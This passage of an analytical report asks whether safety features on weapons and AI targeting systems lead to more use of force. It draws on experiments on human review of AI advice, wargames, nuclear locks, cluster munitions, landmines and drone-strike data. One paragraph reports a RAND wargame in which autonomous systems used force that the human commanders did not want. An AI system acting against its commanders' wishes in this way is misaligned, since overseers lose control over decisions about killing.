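Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI about 18 per cent of the time and cadets about 8 per cent, after adjusting for differences in skill and attitudes to AI. The two surveys were three years apart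 and the cadets knew more about AI, so military training may not fully explain the gap.

Human review probably let through more than 8 per cent of the machine's errors. The number of rounds suggests that Kahn and colleagues based the 8 per cent on every round with wrong advice, including those in which a cadet had already made the same mistake alone and so had nothing to change. Cadets got 23 per cent of the practice rounds wrong. If they did about as badly in the easier rounds, roughly 30 per cent of the machine's errors survived review. Use could then grow only a little more than threefold before the harm returned to its level without review, compared with about twelvefold if 8 per cent survived.

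Cadets also responded strongly to the worthless label. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was "tested" and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory they may be right, because tested systems ought to be more reliable and officers should take that into account. But the result also means that the officers who are best at spotting a machine's errors may be the most easily misled by a bad certificate. Their judgment then depends on the quality of the testing, and the Pentagon has been cutting its testing office.

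Everyone in the task had to form an opinion before seeing the advice, which made independent judgment easier than it would be in a real targeting cell. There, a decision-support system often proposes a target first, so the officer has no independent answer to defend. Requiring officers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's might be a simple way to improve human review, though it would sacrifice some of the speed that armed forces buy such systems for.

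*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong aversion to its advice, especially when many civilians might die, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced this aversion. Explanations are a safeguard, and they made personnel more willing to follow the AI's advice in decisions about killing. That is an improvement if the explanations help people recognise good advice, but it weakens a useful restraint if they merely make all advice sound more convincing.

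The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* reports on other experiments, in which AI advice made no detectable difference, good or bad, to people's decisions because they trusted their own senses.

Paul Lushenko has studied what makes American service members willing to work with AI. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes his survey experiment, which varied nine attributes of a military system, including its use, its results and the oversight it received. Service members trusted a system more when it was precise, had a nonlethal purpose and was under human oversight. His earlier work with Robert Sparrow found cadets optimistic about AI but conservative about how to use and supervise it. Safeguards may therefore lower resistance inside the armed forces as well as among voters. However, the experiment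 measured only trust, which does not necessarily lead to more frequent use.

### What players did when nobody was on board

Surveys and wargames both use hypothetical events. Survey respondents decide alone and within minutes, but wargame players argue with colleagues under time pressure, and researchers can record their reasons. A wargame becomes an experiment when several teams play the same scenario at about the same time and the organiser changes one element for some of them. The drawback is that each team counts as a single observation, however many players it has.

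Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and US Air Force reserve officer, ran games of this kind at MIT and Harvard in 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia, are fighting over a border region. Katunian forces shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage falls on the Katunian side. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

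Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 whose crew of four had died. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike on Katunia, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the probability that the three teams choosing strikes would all be in the crewed games was 1 in 35.

All four drone teams responded to the loss. One recommended a public condemnation and moved future flights away from the border. Another proposed going to the United Nations, threatening sanctions and sending fighter jets to escort the next drones. A third wanted a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth chose a show of force. The teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks. But one team agreed that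 "We are not going to war over a Predator", and players joked about burying the survivors.

Nobody joked about the loss of the crewed aircraft, and an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, even though they knew this could widen the conflict. They still tried to limit the damage. One team settled on hitting a single missile launcher after a cyber officer argued for moving forces into position before using any, an aviator argued for hitting the launcher, and an Army officer argued for destroying a whole company of launchers.

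In the games, the loss of a crewed aircraft always killed four people, so the results could not separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of their deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave a similar story to 158 American officers in a survey and varied the pilot's fate. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they responded more harshly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued.

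These results fit two incidents in 2015. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

Leaders use drones more readily and retaliate mildly when they lose one because no pilot is at risk. They will send a drone on a mission that would otherwise seem too dangerous, and if the enemy destroys it, they have no death to avenge. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. He calls the first effect "moral hazard" and says that drones do not prevent war, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that restraint after the loss of a drone may also tempt the other side to shoot down more of them.

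Under the break-even formula, if drones double the number of confrontations and make each one 60 per cent less likely to become a wider war, the expected number of wider wars falls by 20 per cent. If they make each confrontation only 40 per cent less likely to spread, the number rises by 20 per cent. The games show that drones reduce retaliation in one kind of crisis, but not how large the reduction is in general or how many extra confrontations leaders would start.

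These wargames also leave out the people on the ground. The Predator drone in the scenario was unarmed, and the players decided how to respond to its loss. A government could use armed drones to kill many people without provoking a wider war, and that would count as restraint in a study of retaliation.

Drones stop restraining escalation when a military sends people to protect them. The planned fighter escort would have put American pilots back in range of the missiles, and the next attack might have killed one.

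### Automatic responses and overconfident players

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to decide against a strike, but in a wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, machines could respond before the players had decided anything. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, in which players handled a near-future crisis in East Asia between powers with many autonomous forces. At one point, systems that players had set to act on their own used force in a situation nobody had foreseen, although the human commanders did not want to use force.

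A single game without a comparison group can only show that something is possible. But this one suggests a limit to the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found, which came from people who judged the loss too small to fight over. If software responds first, removing the crew still makes a mission easier to approve, but nobody has time to decide that a lost machine isn't worth a war. Requiring human review would let people make that decision, if it covered retaliation as well as the original mission.

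Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a much larger series of games, with 580 players, and reported them in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams in a nuclear crisis had a cyber exploit, a hidden way into the enemy's nuclear command system. The researchers found little sign that fear of being hacked pushed players to use nuclear weapons first, though they had expected it might. The greater danger came from players who had the exploit, trusted it too much, and then planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

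The players had been told in their instructions that nobody could be sure how much the exploit would disable or for how long, but they "wished away the uncertainty", as Schneider put it in an article carried by The Insider. The comparison with military AI is loose because a cyber exploit is a weapon, not a safeguard. But both the exploit and a certified targeting system offer a commander a cleaner way out of a dangerous situation, and the commander has reasons to believe in it. Printing an accurate error rate on a certificate may therefore prevent less overconfidence than one would hope.

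Expertise seems to have helped, since players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's arsenal.

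## Safety features on earlier weapons

Armed forces have been adding safety features to real weapons for decades. For nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and landmines, we can trace the promises made about these features, the decisions that followed and the results, which wargame players can only imagine. The American government has also declassified some of the private arguments about nuclear weapons.

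### The clean bomb and the test ban

In the spring of 1957, President Eisenhower was under pressure to stop testing nuclear weapons. Tests in the atmosphere spread fallout, radioactive dust that can drift around the world. In *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Hewlett and Holl describe appeals from Japan, India and Albert Schweitzer, and a petition by the chemist Linus Pauling that almost 2,000 scientists signed within a few weeks. In London, Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator, Harold Stassen, was exploring a limited halt with the Soviet Union.

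Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made the weapons, opposed the halt. In April he told colleagues that a halt would mean losing a year of testing just as the United States was about to develop a relatively "clean" hydrogen bomb. Hydrogen bombs get their energy partly from splitting heavy atoms, which produces most of the fallout, and partly from fusing light ones. A clean bomb relies more on fusion. In May the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced that weapons with much less widespread fallout would join the American stockpile.

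On 24 June the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence made their case to Eisenhower in person. Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was sceptical and urged him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

The argument was unusual because it used the fear of fallout to justify more of the tests that caused it. It also had some merit. On 3 July Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, repeated the scientists' claim that the newest bombs were already "96 percent clean". By the break-even formula, it would take 25 such bombs to produce as much fallout as one of the originals. But the improvement did not reduce the blast and heat, which would kill most people near the target. The first full-scale hydrogen device, tested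 in 1952, was about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Even 4 per cent of its fallout could equal the radioactive material from as many as 20 Hiroshima bombs.

Eisenhower kept his offer to suspend tests open. He told reporters that the political and psychological benefits justified a suspension even at some scientific loss, provided that there was enough inspection and a later end to bomb-making. But he had turned down Stassen's proposal for an earlier halt without inspection, and in August he approved Hardtack, a large test series planned for 1958 (Strauss, 1957, *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*).

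*Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records the physicist Isidor Rabi telling Eisenhower in October that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views on the clean bomb had been "a great mistake". He argued mainly on military grounds that an earlier halt to testing would have frozen the American lead before the Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen warhead.

Strauss would probably have opposed a halt to testing even without the clean bomb. He also feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, that American scientists would leave idle laboratories, and that public opinion would make it hard to resume testing. The clean bomb gave him an answer to people who worried about fallout, but Eisenhower's insistence on inspection was an obstacle to a halt whether or not bombs became cleaner.

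In *The President's News Conference* (1958), Eisenhower announced a plan to let scientists chosen by the United Nations watch the explosion of a reduced-fallout, or "clean", bomb in the Pacific that summer. The government later cancelled the demonstration. At another news conference, a reporter told Eisenhower that, according to Senator Anderson, the State Department wanted clean bombs while the military was stockpiling dirtier ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) shows that in June 1958 Dulles was still trying to keep open the option of halting tests after the Pacific series. The United States stopped testing at the end of October and resumed in 1961. If the clean bomb delayed the halt, it did so by about 16 months.

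### Coded locks for weapons in Europe

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code. The idea gained support after members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in late 1960. American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads it stationed with allied forces. But the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told the committee that he had seen "just a token custody" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about sabotage, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons.

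President Kennedy's administration largely paused new shipments of warheads to allied forces in January 1961 while it studied the problem. About 500 warheads were already in place. In the spring of 1962 Kennedy approved roughly 1,000 more, and his officials had to explain the decision to a doubtful congressional committee. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a 1962 record of the meeting, contains their explanation.

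Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon had decided to resume shipments in light of its studies and measures to protect the weapons better. Kennedy had also ordered that the locks get top priority. But when Holifield pressed him, Gilpatric admitted that the warheads would go to Europe before anyone installed the locks.

Gilpatric relied more on promises to allies. The United States had sold them aircraft and missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads, and he said that withholding the warheads now would invite charges of bad faith. He conceded that selling the delivery systems first was the wrong order. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the shipments amounted to spreading nuclear weapons, but the committee did not ask Kennedy to stop them.

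On 6 June Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims in a memo attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962):

- to stop a single deranged person from using a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
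- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle;
- to keep a weapon from working if a group or a foreign government seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon, because the captors would have time to bypass the lock. The benefit also depended on who held the code. A distant headquarters could keep it, but in an emergency commanders could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would return both readiness and control to their earlier levels.

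The locks were clearly more than a selling point, because both General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Holifield feared they might stop the weapons from working. Lemnitzer told the committee in September that a rushed device could leave American troops "disarmed in effect" if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield had pushed for locks on weapons in allied hands, but he objected to putting them on all American ones.

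The number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe still rose by 60 per cent between 1961 and early 1964. By September 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was putting the total number of warheads there at nearly 7,000. Kennedy's administration gave the locks the highest national priority in March 1963 (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963), but Wiesner had expected the full programme to take until August 1964. Much of the growth therefore came before the locks could have been finished.

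The locks mainly secured weapons that were already in Europe or that Washington had already promised. The plan to install the locks may have made it easier for Kennedy to end the pause, but the sales of aircraft and missiles explain the shipments better. Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon in Europe without permission. That was also true before the locks, so the record can't show how much they helped, or whether commanders guarded locked weapons less carefully, as Sagan's argument about overcompensation would imply.

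### The M85 bomblet and the cluster munition treaty

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. By 2007 this danger was the main argument for a ban, and manufacturers had responded with bomblets designed to destroy themselves. The Israeli M85 bomblet had a second fuse meant to destroy it if it did not explode on landing, and its advertised failure rate was 1 per cent or less.

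Britain's defence ministry accepted that answer at first. In March 2007 it withdrew its older cluster munitions but kept the M85, which British forces had fired in Iraq in 2003. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern studied the sites for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, and concluded in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that close to 10 per cent of the M85s there had failed.

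An artillery shell of the kind Britain used holds 49 M85s, so 100 shells scatter 4,900. The advertised failure rate of 1 per cent would leave 49 unexploded, while a rate of 10 per cent would leave 490. In the second case, a clearance team that relied on the advertised rate might stop searching with 441 still in the fields.

The gap between the M85's advertised failure rate and its failure rate in Lebanon also changes how much extra use would cancel the benefit. If the M85 replaced an older bomblet that failed 20 per cent of the time, an army could fire 20 times as many shells before leaving as many unexploded bomblets as before, assuming the M85 failed at the advertised rate. It could fire only twice as many if the M85 failed as often as it did in Lebanon.

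Tests tend to use firm, level ground, but in Lebanon bomblets fell among trees and into soft soil. The second fuse was also not a fully independent backup, because a bomblet that did not arm properly as it fell might not be able to self-destruct either.

Most of the bomblets Israel used in Lebanon were older types that could not self-destruct, and it fired enormous numbers of them. Its use of bomblets there therefore does not show that the M85's advertised failure rate made it fire more. The M85 did show that a test result could be wrong by a factor of ten.

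That finding influenced the treaty. Some governments had wanted to exempt any bomblet with a low enough failure rate. The negotiators who met in Dublin in May 2008 refused, and wrote an exception based on design. Under Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a weapon escapes the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
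- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that makes it deactivate itself.

Anyone can count and weigh submunitions without trusting the seller's tests. The M85 fails both the number and weight limits, and during the Dublin conference Britain agreed to give it up. The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells that each carry two sensor-guided submunitions for attacking armoured vehicles, are exempt. The exception probably made the treaty easier for Germany and France to accept. The technical standard kept some weapons in service but helped to ban a much larger and more dangerous group.

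### One per cent in American policy

The United States stayed out of the Dublin talks on a cluster munitions treaty. In June 2008, three weeks after the talks ended, Defense Secretary Robert Gates issued a standard under which American forces would, after 2018, use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, they could use the old ones with a senior regional commander's approval. The new treaty, which many American allies were about to sign, and bills in Congress to restrict the weapons were barriers to their continued use. Gates offered the standard as a way to reduce harm to civilians without giving up a weapon that the Pentagon considered useful.

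The standard was less strict than its numerical limit suggested, because it counted only bomblets that failed "after arming" and left out those that hit the ground without arming. Such a bomblet may be less sensitive, but a child who finds it can't tell whether it armed.

The standard still led the Pentagon to begin disposing of old stocks and the US Army to buy a rocket warhead that scatters tungsten fragments instead of bomblets. American forces are known to have used cluster munitions only once between 2008 and 2017, in a 2009 strike in Yemen, so if the standard was meant to make these weapons easier to use, it had little success.

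Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline in November 2017, 13 months before it was due to take effect. The Pentagon did not have enough replacements and wanted the old munitions available for a major war, such as one in Korea. Commanders could keep approving their use indefinitely, although new purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent standard or have other safety features. The promise had let the Pentagon keep the old weapons for nine years while telling critics that a deadline was coming. But officials may well have believed the promise in 2008, and the Pentagon had already destroyed some of its stocks.

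Exports are a better example of a standard that enabled use. At the end of 2007, Congress banned the transfer of cluster munitions that exceeded the 1 per cent failure rate. American officials judged that the CBU-105, a bomb with 40 sensor-guided submunitions, met this standard, and the United States sold it to Saudi Arabia. After the Saudi-led coalition dropped it in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found submunitions that had not worked as advertised. The Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia in 2016, and the manufacturer stopped making the weapon. The law also blocked exports of every less reliable American type, so it may well have prevented more sales than it allowed.

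In July 2023, President Biden decided to send Ukraine artillery shells full of older bomblets. The Pentagon said it had picked shells with a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent, and put the rate for Russian ones at 30 to 40 per cent. Earlier Pentagon figures for the same family of American shells were around 14 per cent. Each shell holds 72 bomblets, so 1,000 shells would leave about 1,700 unexploded bomblets at a rate of 2.35 per cent and about 10,000 at 14 per cent. Measuring the true rate will be hard, because both armies have fired cluster munitions over the same ground.

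Even a failure rate of 2.35 per cent was more than twice the legal limit for exports, so Biden had to waive the law on grounds of national security. His main reason for the transfer was that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. He used the failure rate to answer objections from allies and members of his own party. A few days later, the House of Representatives rejected a ban on the transfer by 276 votes to 147. We don't know how many of the 276 cared about the failure rate, but Ukraine's need would have been a strong argument without it.

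### Mines that destroy themselves

Self-destructing landmines have been central to American mine policy for almost 30 years. A soldier or a machine sets the mine to blow itself up after anywhere from a few hours to about two weeks. If that fails, the battery runs down within a few months and the mine stops working. While active, it is no better than an older mine at distinguishing a child from a soldier.

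In 1997, President Clinton's negotiators asked for an exception to the proposed mine-ban treaty that would have let the United States keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines packed with its anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the treaty they signed that year prohibits all anti-personnel mines that a victim can set off. Clinton did not sign it, but he planned to stop using such mines, including self-destructing ones, outside Korea by 2003.

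President George W. Bush reversed part of that plan in 2004. His administration argued that the humanitarian problem came from "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous for years, and that self-destructing mines hardly contributed to it. It kept self-destructing mines available for use anywhere, indefinitely, and gave up the goal of joining the treaty. It also promised to stop using all persistent mines after 2010, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. The self-destruct feature therefore helped the military keep one class of mine while contributing to the decision to retire another.

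Later presidents kept changing the rule:

| Year | Decision on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama bans their use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump allows self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden restores the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden approves self-destructing mines for Ukraine |
| 2025 | Hegseth orders an end to Biden's limits, according to the Washington Post |

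In 2020 Pentagon officials said that a self-destructing mine had only a six-in-a-million chance of remaining active after its set period. Such mines failed more often in the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces scattered about 118,000 of them. At the 99.99 per cent reliability the Pentagon claimed then, about 12 should have been left over. GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor had found almost 2,000 in one sector of Kuwait, which implies a failure rate of at least 1.7 per cent. Some of these may never have armed and so may have been less dangerous, but clearance teams still had to deal with them all.

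Even at that rate, the feature could still be very valuable. Suppose an old mine stays dangerous for 15 years and a new one for 15 days, except for 1.7 per cent that last as long as the old kind. The average danger period falls from about 5,500 days to about 108. If each day of danger were equally harmful, an army would have to lay about 50 times as many mines to cancel the gain. That assumption makes the new mines look safer than they are, because aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of them within minutes, perhaps while civilians are still fleeing. But the calculation also leaves out the battery, which should disable most of the mines in which the feature fails.

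American forces made little use of these mines even when policy allowed them. Between the Gulf War and 2024, outside monitors identified only one use, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. That period includes the years when Bush's policy allowed these mines anywhere and American forces were fighting two large ground wars.

The 2024 transfer of American mines to Ukraine better supports the idea that safeguards speed deployment. Biden had banned such transfers two years earlier, and Ukraine belongs to the mine-ban treaty, which makes no exception for self-destructing mines. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, said that Russian infantry were now leading the attacks and that Ukraine needed something to slow them. He added that the American mines would not stay active and would be safer than the ones Ukrainians were making. If the American mines did replace more dangerous homemade ones,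 the transfer may have reduced the long-term danger to civilians even though it weakened the treaty.

### Leaving the mine-ban treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine-ban treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Ukraine has declared that it is suspending the mine-ban treaty, although the treaty doesn't let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

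The five governments justified leaving the Mine Ban Treaty mainly by the threat from Russia, though they also promised to keep to the laws of war and protect civilians. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they had watched minefields slow both armies in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving because the threat had grown and their forces needed more freedom in how they defended their territory. Finland, which had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, gave similar reasons.

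Self-destructing mines had been available for decades while these countries were in the treaty, so a new safety claim can't explain why they left. A government that wants a permanent barrier along its border also has little use for a mine that destroys itself after two weeks. Fear of invasion reduced political resistance to mines faster than any promise of safety had, in countries where the public had accepted the ban.

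### What a few cases can establish about cause

These cases are well known partly because somebody promised safety and a public argument followed. Weapons that failed a safety test and never entered service get much less attention. The cases can therefore show that a promise sometimes helps a weapon survive, but not how often, and they probably exaggerate the role of promises for weapons in general.

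Timing can still rule out some explanations. The warheads shipped to Europe in the spring of 1962 had no locks yet, so locks can't have made them safer, although the plan to install them could have won support. The self-destruct feature can't by itself explain why American mine policy changed direction in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025, because the mines were much the same throughout. The president's party predicts those changes better. The feature may still have been necessary for the looser policies, since Bush and Trump both excluded persistent mines.

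Private records are more informative than speeches. Gilpatric's admission that the locks would come after the warheads is good evidence because it weakened his own case. Similar records on cluster munitions and mines, such as the advice Bush received before 2004 or Biden received before the transfers to Ukraine, would show whether officials had refused a weapon until they learned of its safety feature. If officials under one president refused a weapon, then approved it with a better fuse against the same enemy, that would be much stronger evidence than any of these cases provides.

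## Drones and AI-assisted targeting in war

Armed drones have a longer wartime record than any AI targeting system. American forces and the CIA have used them since 2001. Officials have praised their precision, one president tightened the rules on civilian harm partway through that period, and independent groups have counted the strikes and the dead. The record of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran is more secret, but journalists have learned some of how officers there checked the systems' proposed targets.

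### The near-certainty rule

President Obama's officials called drone strikes "exceptionally surgical and precise". Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, hosts counts that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from press and official reports. The Bureau recorded 563 strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Obama, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. In 2016 the White House estimated that such strikes had killed 64 to 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau's estimate was 380 to 801, about six times as high. CNA, an American research organisation, suggests that gaps like this arise partly because civilian deaths from air strikes can be hard to recognise when they happen.

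In May 2013 Obama announced a stricter standard for strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty that they had identified the right person and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed some civilian deaths.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, used the Bureau's data to estimate what the rule did in Pakistan. Obama-era officials told them that the administration had begun applying it well before the speech, and they date the change to July 2011. Their totals, which use the midpoint of each range of estimates, divide the campaign into three periods:

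| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to the May 2013 speech | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the speech, to 2019 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

Raman and colleagues estimate that the rule prevented about 320 civilian deaths. They found no sudden change in the number of strikes when it took effect, so there is no sign that this safeguard led to more force in Pakistan. Strikes later became much rarer, but the rule may not be the reason. Airwars mentions a Pakistani ground offensive, a six-month pause for peace talks and a possible shortage of targets.

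The benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly by searching the same data for a break in the trend, so a test for a drop at that date was likely to find one. In the most cautious version of their test, the drop is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) collects figures from the think tank New America, which counted 100 strikes in Pakistan in 2010 and 14 to 19 civilian deaths. The Bureau counted 128 strikes and at least 89 civilian deaths for the same year. On New America's figures, strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed about one civilian for every five strikes in both 2010 and 2012, but the rate was much higher in 2011. The fall in deaths after mid-2011 could therefore be a return to the 2010 rate after one bad year.

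Neither tracker's figures suggest that the rule encouraged strikes in Pakistan. Yemen is a possible exception, because New America counted 12 strikes there in 2011 and 56 in 2012. But al-Qaeda had seized territory there during 2011, which gave Obama a reason to attack regardless of the rule.

### The precision problem

The near-certainty standard limited which targets officials could approve. If the limit stays the same, a more accurate weapon increases the number of targets that fall within it. American planners use software to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill, and a lawyer compares the estimate with a cutoff that depends on policy.

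Suppose the cutoff is one expected civilian death per strike. An air force has ten targets in open country, where each strike would kill 0.5 civilians on average, and ten in villages, where each would kill four. It attacks only the first ten and kills five civilians. A new missile then cuts the harm at every target by 80 per cent. Each village strike would now kill 0.8 civilians on average, so the cutoff allows it. If the air force attacks all twenty targets, it kills nine civilians, although every strike is within the cutoff and every target is safer to attack than before. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 when the missile is introduced would rule out the village strikes again and reduce the toll to one.

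Average deaths per strike in this example still fall, from 0.5 to 0.45, so an official could truthfully say that strikes had become more precise even though total deaths had risen by 80 per cent.

The Pakistan campaign allows a rough version of the break-even test. Airwars' *The Bush Years* lists 51 strikes and 167 to 332 civilian deaths under Bush. The Bureau counted 373 strikes and 257 to 634 civilian deaths under Obama. Civilian deaths per strike fell by 74 to 79 per cent, so strikes could have multiplied by about 3.8 to 4.8 before total civilian deaths exceeded those under Bush. Strikes multiplied by 7.3, and total civilian deaths rose by 54 to 91 per cent.

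However, Bush's campaign lasted about four and a half years, from June 2004, and Obama's lasted eight. There were about 4.2 times as many strikes per year under Obama, which is within the break-even range, and annual deaths hardly changed. On a per-year basis, the offset was about 85 to 113 per cent. This result depends heavily on a single attack on a religious school in October 2006, which killed at least 80 civilians. Without that attack, the break-even multiple falls to between 2.5 and 2.9, and annual deaths clearly rose under Obama.

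The growth in strikes cancelled roughly all of the improvement per strike. This offset is unusually large compared with those in the civilian studies of seat belts and helmets, but it does not show that the improvement caused the growth. Obama wanted to pursue al-Qaeda while withdrawing from ground wars, and drones protected American troops whether or not they spared Pakistani civilians. Raman and colleagues attribute the increase to this kind of moral hazard. Obama later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

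### Replacing force or adding to it

Whether these strikes did net harm depends on what would have happened without them. If Obama would otherwise have sent bombers or commandos after the same people, drones may have saved civilians. If he would have left most of those people alone, nearly all the deaths from the strikes were additional, offset by any deaths the strikes prevented by killing their targets.

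Drones probably replaced some uses of force and added others. They let the United States attack people in places where a raid would have endangered American soldiers and offended Pakistan. But strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, while Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan, so that year's strikes accompanied a larger ground war. The increase in Yemen also looks more like new force than a substitute for an existing campaign.

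Drone strikes were also not clearly less deadly to civilians than strikes by ordinary aircraft. Common Dreams (2016) reports that, by the government's own estimate, covert strikes killed about one civilian for every seven attacks, while UN figures imply one for every 11 international air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a strike on a house in a village differs from one in support of troops under fire. A proper comparison would need the same targets attacked in both ways, or at least a list of the targets officials declined to attack with other weapons, which no government has published.

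Death counts also leave out other harm, such as displacement. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that phone records from Yemen show people fled after American strikes, including strikes that killed no civilians. A campaign of many strikes can drive many families from their homes even if each strike kills few people.

### Looser rules and early AI in Somalia

In Somalia, the United States relaxed the near-certainty rule and introduced targeting AI at about the same time. Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian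 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, so there was no safety gain for the extra strikes to offset. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from striking more often, and the other 19 from more deaths per strike.

Maven may have had little to do with either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which exempted strikes there from the near-certainty rule, and had let lower-ranking commanders approve them. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that nobody can separate Maven's effect from that of the other factors. The timing fits the view that the old rule had been restraining commanders. It doesn't support the claim Palantir, Maven's main contractor, made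 to Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

A 2019 attack in Syria shows how better detection can create an additional target. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a van that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. Software can detect a van without identifying the people inside, and this van might not have been attacked if the system had been less capable.

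Civilian harm in Somalia has since become harder to measure. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. The number of strikes is still public.

### Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel suggests buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Belfer Center describes both as tools for "high-precision targeting".

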